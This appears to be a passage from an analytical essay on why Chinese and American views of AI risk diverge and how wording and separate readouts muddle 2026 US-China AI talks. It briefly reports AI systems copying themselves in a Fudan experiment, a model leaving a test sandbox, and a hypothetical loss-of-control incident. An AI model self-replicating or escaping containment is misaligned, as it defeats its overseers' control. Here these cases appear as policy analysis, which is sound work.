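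The timing of Chinese arguments for slowing down may also reflect the foreign ministry's position. *People's Daily* printed Zeng's argument in January. After the ministry dismissed the American calls in September, The Paper still published one, but by a French author. In November, Qing Yuan warned about human survival without calling for a slowdown. Three texts are too few to establish a pattern, but they are what we would expect if writers can discuss the danger but hesitate to contradict the ministry about the remedy.

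Limits on speech explain what people leave unsaid much better than they explain what people choose to argue. Gao and Gong gave reasons for their view, and nothing suggests that they were repeating an official line. Xinhua's Chinese report on the Hong Kong forum left out their side of the dispute too. It quoted university leaders on cooperation and Hong Kong's justice secretary on the city's role as a platform for dialogue. Gao agreed with the government, so censorship of dissent can't explain the omission. Xinhua probably preferred the ceremonial speeches. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* likewise warns that censorship is only part of why Chinese society has responded to AI differently.

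### Growth and the people who gain from it

Beijing hopes that AI and robotics can drive growth now that the property market no longer does, according to openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind*. The article also links popular enthusiasm for AI to a saying that Chinese children learn at school: "Backwardness brings on beatings by others." If this explanation is right, officials and companies would resist slowing down whatever they think about remote dangers, and most of them do.

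Officials' expectations of AI help explain the difference. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China is racing to build AGI. Its conclusion, quoted in *Comprehensive up to date resources*, favours the sceptic, citing no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, no central project to build it, and more official talk about industrial automation. The Wire China also argues that China does not appear to be racing. An official who expects better factories rather than superintelligence will see much to lose and little to gain from slowing down. Company founders are often more ambitious. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin says he named the company after its "moonshot" mission to reach AGI, according to a newsletter reposted on Personal Learnings.

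American companies want growth just as much, which weakens this explanation. Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion in a share sale, at a valuation of around $2 trillion, when Amodei called for a slowdown. The *Global Times* argues that the call suited the sale because Anthropic could present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership. But if the profit motive leads Chinese companies to reject a slowdown and American companies to propose one, it doesn't predict on its own which side a company will take. Market position is a better predictor, since a slowdown that preserves the current ranking helps the leading companies.

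Chinese officials do not always put growth first. The government has pressed employers to slow job losses, as Rapley notes, which may delay some of the gains from automation.

### Export controls

In his September essay, Amodei also urged the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic similarly supports talking to China about safety, but thinks talks are most likely to succeed if the United States first tightens export controls and protects its lead. Chinese readers can see from these proposals alone that they would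 hold China back more than the United States.

Chinese critics mostly attacked the proposal's author and terms rather than the idea that AI is dangerous, as one would expect if export controls are the main reason for their hostility. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticises "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but does not say that AI is safe. The *Global Times* even argued that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia says in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms. By contrast, Hinton, who was not selling a rival model, was heard respectfully in Shanghai.

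Some suspicion would exist even without the chip dispute. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the slowdown proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to protect itself, and Chinese critics make almost the same charge.

Some commentators also apply the containment theory too flexibly. Experts whom Qi quotes say that executives who want to slow down and officials who refuse are both trying to preserve American dominance. If opposite policies count as evidence for the theory, neither is strong evidence. One of these experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, did make a testable prediction: "No company will actually slow down." Two short delays contradict him. OpenAI paused its strongest model that same month, and Anthropic later postponed its next one.

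A proposal without export controls would better test how much the chip controls matter. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the two countries negotiate limits on how many gigawatts of new data centres can be built. If Beijing rejected that as well, the chip controls would look less important. But equal limits on new construction would keep the country that already has more capacity ahead, so a refusal would not be conclusive.

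### Philosophical traditions

Some writers trace the difference to Confucian harmony, Daoist balance or a more collective idea of ethics. If they are right, Chinese authors should use these traditions to explain AI risk and broadly agree with one another. The traditions may have influenced Zeng's hope for an altruistic superintelligence. But the view of machines as tools comes from Marxism, a European philosophy that the Party now teaches, so the influence of that view reflects the Party's authority more than an ancient Chinese outlook.

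A shared Chinese tradition is the weakest of the five explanations. Most of the ideas in the Chinese debate are easy to trace abroad. Zhong Yan explains misalignment with Bostrom's paperclips, and Yang Qingfeng's group builds its theory on Sloterdijk and Hobbes. The most Chinese element of the group's work, the story of the physician Bian Que, illustrates an argument for early action that a doctor in any country would accept. ChinaTalk's *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki* describes a Chinese online community whose recommended podcasts, talks and AI leaders come mostly from Silicon Valley. A shared tradition also cannot explain why Zeng wants to wait and Gao does not.

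### Is defining AI risk a contest for power?

Dong, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes an argument that applies to both debates. Governments usually identify a danger and then decide how to control it. Dong thinks AI has reversed this order because nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction which of its risks is greatest. Dong argues that countries and companies first choose an account of the risk that suits them, then identify technical threats that fit it. If others accept that account as "scientific consensus", the countries and companies promoting it gain influence over technology, markets and international rules.

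Dong argues that American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it, while Europe's emphasis on "trustworthy AI" extends its experience of regulating data. Dong applies the same argument to China, whose description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance, and to companies that choose safety tests favouring their own methods. A year later, during the slowdown dispute, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences applied the idea only to the Americans, telling the *Global Times* that their proposal was a fight for "the power to define the rules".

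But a risk can be real even if the people warning about it stand to gain. If a company that sells water filters warns about lead in the pipes, its interest in selling filters is a good reason to test the water, but not to assume the result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same point about AI that escapes human control, arguing that "AI itself wins the race" and every country loses. Chen's *Global Times* report makes a similar point, that declaring a winner would not make shared risks disappear.

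Dong accepts much of this, writing that "construction doesn't mean denying reality" and that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential. AI risk also differs less from older dangers than Dong suggests. Industries and governments fought over the risks of radioactive fallout and climate change too, and better measurements narrowed those disputes. AI researchers have begun to produce comparable evidence. When Fudan scientists test whether a model can copy itself, or British testers find one leaving a sandbox, others can examine the result without trusting anyone's motives. Such tests are much less useful for estimating the chance of human extinction, so Dong's argument is strongest on that question.

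The larger disagreement is about Dong's remedy. Dong wants "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different rules and learn from one another, instead of one global framework. This could work well for deepfakes or job losses, because countries can avoid repeating each other's mistakes. But if an AI system copied itself across borders, one country's failed experiment would harm the others before they could learn from it.

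## How do wording and attribution affect international talks on AI safety?

If a dangerous AI system can cross borders, governments need a way to agree on limits and warn one another. Scientists from China and the West have written down such limits in Chinese and English. The American and Chinese governments have also held talks, but after each summit in 2026 they published separate accounts. Those accounts differ on what the leaders agreed to and even on the name of the technology, and translation explains only some of the differences.

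### From Bletchley to the Beijing red lines

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The risks it listed included "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This phrase could describe a superintelligence that resists shutdown or a chatbot that ignores its instructions, so a government could sign without deciding which it feared. The vagueness made broad agreement easier. The signatories took on no new duties, but Singer and colleagues think the presence of leading Chinese figures at Bletchley helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though it ranked below economic growth.

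The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, produced more exact language. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on several "red lines" for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They said this includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

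The Chinese version is very close to the English. It uses 复制或改进自身 for "copy or improve itself", with the verb from 递归自我改进 (recursive self-improvement) rather than the looser 进化 ("evolve"), and 明确批准和协助 for "explicit approval and assistance". It also keeps the requirement that a system should not be *able* to do this, which is stricter than saying that it should not do it.

The word "and" makes it unclear whether the red line requires both approval and assistance or only approval. In Fudan University's self-replication experiment, the researchers told AI systems to copy themselves and then gave them no help, so the systems had approval but no assistance. They crossed the red line if it requires both, as the title of the Fudan paper implies, but not if approval is enough. The same question arises when a company gives an AI system a research task in one sentence and lets it do most of the work.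 The company has approved the task, but it may not have approved each improvement the system makes, and it has hardly assisted. The Chinese text has the same ambiguity, so a better translation would not resolve it.

The scientists signed as individuals, so their statement did not commit either government. It is good evidence that prominent people in both countries could agree on a limit to self-improvement, but a headline such as "China and the West agree on AI red lines" would overstate its authority.

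### Who speaks for China on AI safety?

After the Bletchley summit, several governments set up AI safety institutes. China's counterpart appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Chinese name puts development before safety and describes only a research network, whereas "Association" suggests an organisation with members.

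The Chinese name is the better description because, as Singer and colleagues explain, CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions. Its members include the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state think tank CAICT and Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number CnAISDA uses. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and has done little work on AI. It may be there to provide administrative support or to represent the development side. CnAISDA's best-known experts are Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

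CnAISDA's leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They think the arrangement suits the Party, which gains a voice in foreign discussions without having to impose new rules on Chinese developers or choose one institution to lead on AI safety.

Foreign officials could easily overestimate CnAISDA's role. Its representatives have described it in English as China's version of an AI safety institute, so a British official may expect it to test new models and have access to the companies that make them. CnAISDA shows few signs of doing such work itself, although several of its members do. Its main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. It could realistically promise to share research, but it could not promise on its own that a Chinese company would delay a model.

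Xue and Fu can take a foreign proposal to decision-makers, so CnAISDA is more than a university club. It is a coalition, but Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

The American institute has also been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one has replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The Chinese body's English name includes "safety", but the American and British names no longer do. A diplomat looking for counterparts would do better to ask what each body may test, whom it reports to and what it can sign than to compare names.

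### The government dialogue of 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. The two governments had held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and they launched a new dialogue around the time of the visit. A week later, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described Chinese experts as "cautiously optimistic" about it. One reason for caution was that Trump's science adviser had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) notes. Another was that, two days before Trump arrived, American prosecutors had unsealed an case charging a California mayor with acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

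The leaders also gave the relationship a new name, which Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) renders in English as "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". To specialists in nuclear weapons, "strategic stability" usually means that neither side would gain by striking first. Xi used the phrase much more broadly, for a relationship with more cooperation than conflict, limits on competition and manageable differences. The leaders applied the label to issues as varied as tariffs and drugs, so a reader with a background in arms control might wrongly expect talks about missiles.

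Xi and Trump met again at the White House on 24 September, and reports disagree about whether the AI dialogue was new. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) says the September meeting launched it. In China's readout, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"), Xi says the two sides can "continue" (继续开展) their AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, calls the November session the "next exchange", which fits Xi's wording. The simplest explanation is that one dialogue began in May and got a new American name in September, although someone counting announcements could easily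 record two.

The White House also announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Xinhua's readout of the talks does not mention it, and according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Beijing did not immediately comment. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced the agreement on 26 September. A Chinese readout summarizes what the leaders told each other, so the omission of a practical arrangement is weak evidence that China rejected it.

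CBS News called this an "AI safety channel" in its headline. The White House's word, "incidents", is broader and could include a hacker successfully using an obedient AI system as well as a system that escapes its developer. Xi's remarks that day were mostly about misuse. He proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the abuse and malicious use (滥用恶用) of AI, and added that people must keep control of the technology.

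### "Super Intelligence"

CBS News reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Some outlets left out the attribution. The summary of Stan's article, for example, states as fact that the two leaders "agreed to call AI super intelligence".

China's foreign ministry described its position differently, according to the Chinese text in Guancha's *美方使用“超级智能”一词代替“人工智能”，外交部回应* (2026) ("The US uses 'super intelligence' in place of 'artificial intelligence'; the foreign ministry responds"). The ministry said it attached importance to the American position and "also respects the American side's 提法". A 提法 is a way of putting something, and Chinese officials often use the word for set political phrases. The ministry added that all sides could exchange views and "seek consensus" (寻求共识) as the technology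 developed. There would have been little need to seek consensus on the new term if Xi had already agreed to it. The spokesperson also used 人工智能, "artificial intelligence", throughout the reply.

The English versions are all defensible, but they shift towards suggesting that China supports the U.S. policy. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that China respects the Americans' "choice of the term". In ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the ministry respects "the U.S. formulation", but the headline has Beijing respecting the "move", which sounds like support for the policy. A government can respect another's wording by not disputing it, without intending to adopt it.

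On 29 September Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official communications, policy documents and websites. The legal definition of AI stayed in force for the time being. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that regulators had 60 days to define the new term. Agencies therefore had to start using it before it had an official definition.

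Some Chinese analysts looked for a strategy behind the change. In *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (2026) ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'"), Mei Yang argues that Washington was turning AI from a matter of industrial innovation into a project of national competition. Mei points to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up on 4 October under the director of national intelligence. It reports directly to the president and brings together people from intelligence, trade regulation and defence research. Mei compares it to the cross-departmental "leading groups" that Chinese leaders use to manage their own priorities.

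Mei also thinks the new name works as a "firewall" (防火墙), so that fear of future machines does less harm to the present industry. In Mei's account, today's models and data centres remain "artificial intelligence", which the United States wants to speed up, while "super intelligence" means future systems whose dangers governments can deal with later.

The evidence does not fit the firewall theory well. Trump's order applies the new name to existing technology, which removes the distinction the firewall would need. Mei's own example shows this, since Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia, started calling ordinary data centres "super intelligence factories". Mei is more convincing on the political motive, because a grander name may make the industry sound like more of an opportunity and less of a threat. But a president's taste in names could also explain much of the episode. The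 Super Intelligence Force is better evidence of a national strategy than the name is.

Another Chinese scholar, Jiang Yuhao, thought the name was irrelevant. According to ChinaTechNews's summary of Jiang's article in a Chinese policy journal, new terminology does not change the fact that AI has not raised productivity much outside the technology sector.

Trump's use of "super intelligence" for AI in general creates a translation problem, because 超级智能 was already the Chinese word for superintelligence in the strict sense. In Xinhua's September readout, Trump says that 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) concerns the future of humanity. In its November readout, he proposes closer cooperation in "agricultural products, energy, 超级智能 and other fields". The second translation is closer to Trump's wording but more likely to mislead. A Chinese reader who knows Zeng Yi's warnings could think that the American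 president had offered to develop superintelligence jointly with China, as one more item of trade.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua published China's readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), that afternoon. The fullest American account of what they agreed on AI came the next day in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interview with CNBC. AsiaOne carries the Reuters report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The table's American column also includes press reports of what Trump said.

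| Matter | American side, as reported | China's readout |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent spoke only of military decisions | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control |
| AI in military decisions | Bessent: people should always take part | Absent |
| Guardrails | The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance) | Absent; Xi calls for communication and coordination to prevent AI 安全 risks |
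| Superintelligence | Trump: they discussed it but did not go into a definition (BigGo Finance) | Only in Trump's remarks, as a field for cooperation |
| Advanced chips | Bessent: Nvidia's H200 is still the best chip China may buy | Absent |
| "Strategic stability" | Not in Bessent's account | The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan |

The reported agreement on guardrails is the least certain item. It comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) supports a weaker claim, that Trump said the two leaders wanted to cooperate on AI safety rules. Xi's sentence in the Chinese readout is consistent with both accounts but lists no measures.

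Trump's position was also hard to summarise. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. A president can oppose global regulation and still want an understanding with one rival, but a reader who saw only one of these headlines would misjudge how much Trump was offering.

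The military item matters most. Bessent called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, but China's readout omitted it. There are at least three possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to it, and Xinhua may have treated it as part of keeping AI under human control. Xi may have said something general about human control, which Bessent then applied to weapons. Or Chinese officials may have preferred not to publish a commitment about their armed forces. China's readout had also omitted the September incident channel, which is a reason not to assume that Bessent made up the military item.

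Bessent's own wording varies in scope. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version of the rule but probably not the other two.

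He also said "SI" rather than "AI". If he meant AI in general, as the Trump administration does when it uses the term, the rule covers systems that armies already have. If he meant superintelligence in the usual sense, the rule restricts machines that don't exist yet. English-speaking officials in Washington would know which he meant, but a Chinese officer who read 超级智能 ("superintelligence") in a translation might not.

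The two Chinese readouts use different words for human control. In September Xi spoke of 管控 ("management and control"), and in November of 控制 ("control"). 管控 has an administrative connotation, and Xi used it again in November for managing disagreements between the two countries. English reports use "human control" both times, so a researcher who wanted to argue that Xi's concern had moved from regulating AI towards keeping control of machines would have to work from the Chinese. But the difference may mean nothing, and two sentences would be weak evidence of such a shift.

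### Is translation really the obstacle?

The record of these talks gives some support to the view that language problems are exaggerated. The scientists in Beijing produced matching texts on a difficult subject. Chinese specialists follow English-language research closely, large Chinese audiences know the main American essays on AI risk, and unofficial talks have already produced bilingual glossaries. Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA as a sign that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. When the two governments disagreed about the term "super intelligence", China's foreign ministry answered politely and the talks went on.

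Interests and distrust have clearly damaged the talks more than wording has. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. In the interview about the military agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In September, Xi had asked that the two countries each develop their strengths "rather than guard against each other" (而不是相互设防). Both sides understood these statements, so agreed definitions would not have settled their disputes over chips and export controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) likewise describes a warm meeting that left those disputes open.

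But outsiders still cannot tell what the leaders agreed about AI in war, and the main cause is the lack of a published joint text rather than interests. Negotiators of a joint statement have to compare the two languages line by line before anyone signs, as the scientists did in Beijing. With separate readouts, each government chooses what to include as well as how to word it, so there is no shared text to compare. Even a perfect English translation of Xinhua's November readout would not contain the word "military".

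Older disputes between China and the United States show that ambiguous wording can help or harm. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. The American ambassador wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for landing without clearance. Chinese state media translated this as 深表歉意, which reads as an apology, while American officials maintained that they had not apologised. China released the 24 crew members. Each government could give its public its own interpretation of the wording, and once the crew were home, the two governments did not have to agree on what it meant.

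In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认, which often means "recognises". American officials told the Senate that they were bound by the English, and the two governments have disagreed about the commitment ever since. An AI red line is more like the communiqué than the letter, because people would have to apply it repeatedly to systems that its drafters had not seen. Vague wording could get governments to sign, but each could then decide for itself whether a new system had crossed the line.

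Translation would matter most on the incident channel. Suppose an American official tells China that a laboratory has had a "loss-of-control incident" and that some Chinese servers may be affected. An interpreter writes 失控, which in Chinese policy texts can also cover misuse. The Chinese duty officer must then decide whether the servers face a runaway program or an attack by people. If it is a runaway program, the Americans may be able to help shut it down, but if it looks like an attack, the officer may suspect the Americans of launching it. The two governments could prevent this confusion with little effort by agreeing in advance on a bilingual form with separate boxes for what the system did, whether a person told it to and whether anyone can still stop it.

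Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could state Bessent's point about military AI in one sentence. If the two governments publish that sentence in English and Chinese, and it uses "artificial intelligence" or defines "super intelligence", outsiders can check whether the leaders agreed on the same thing.
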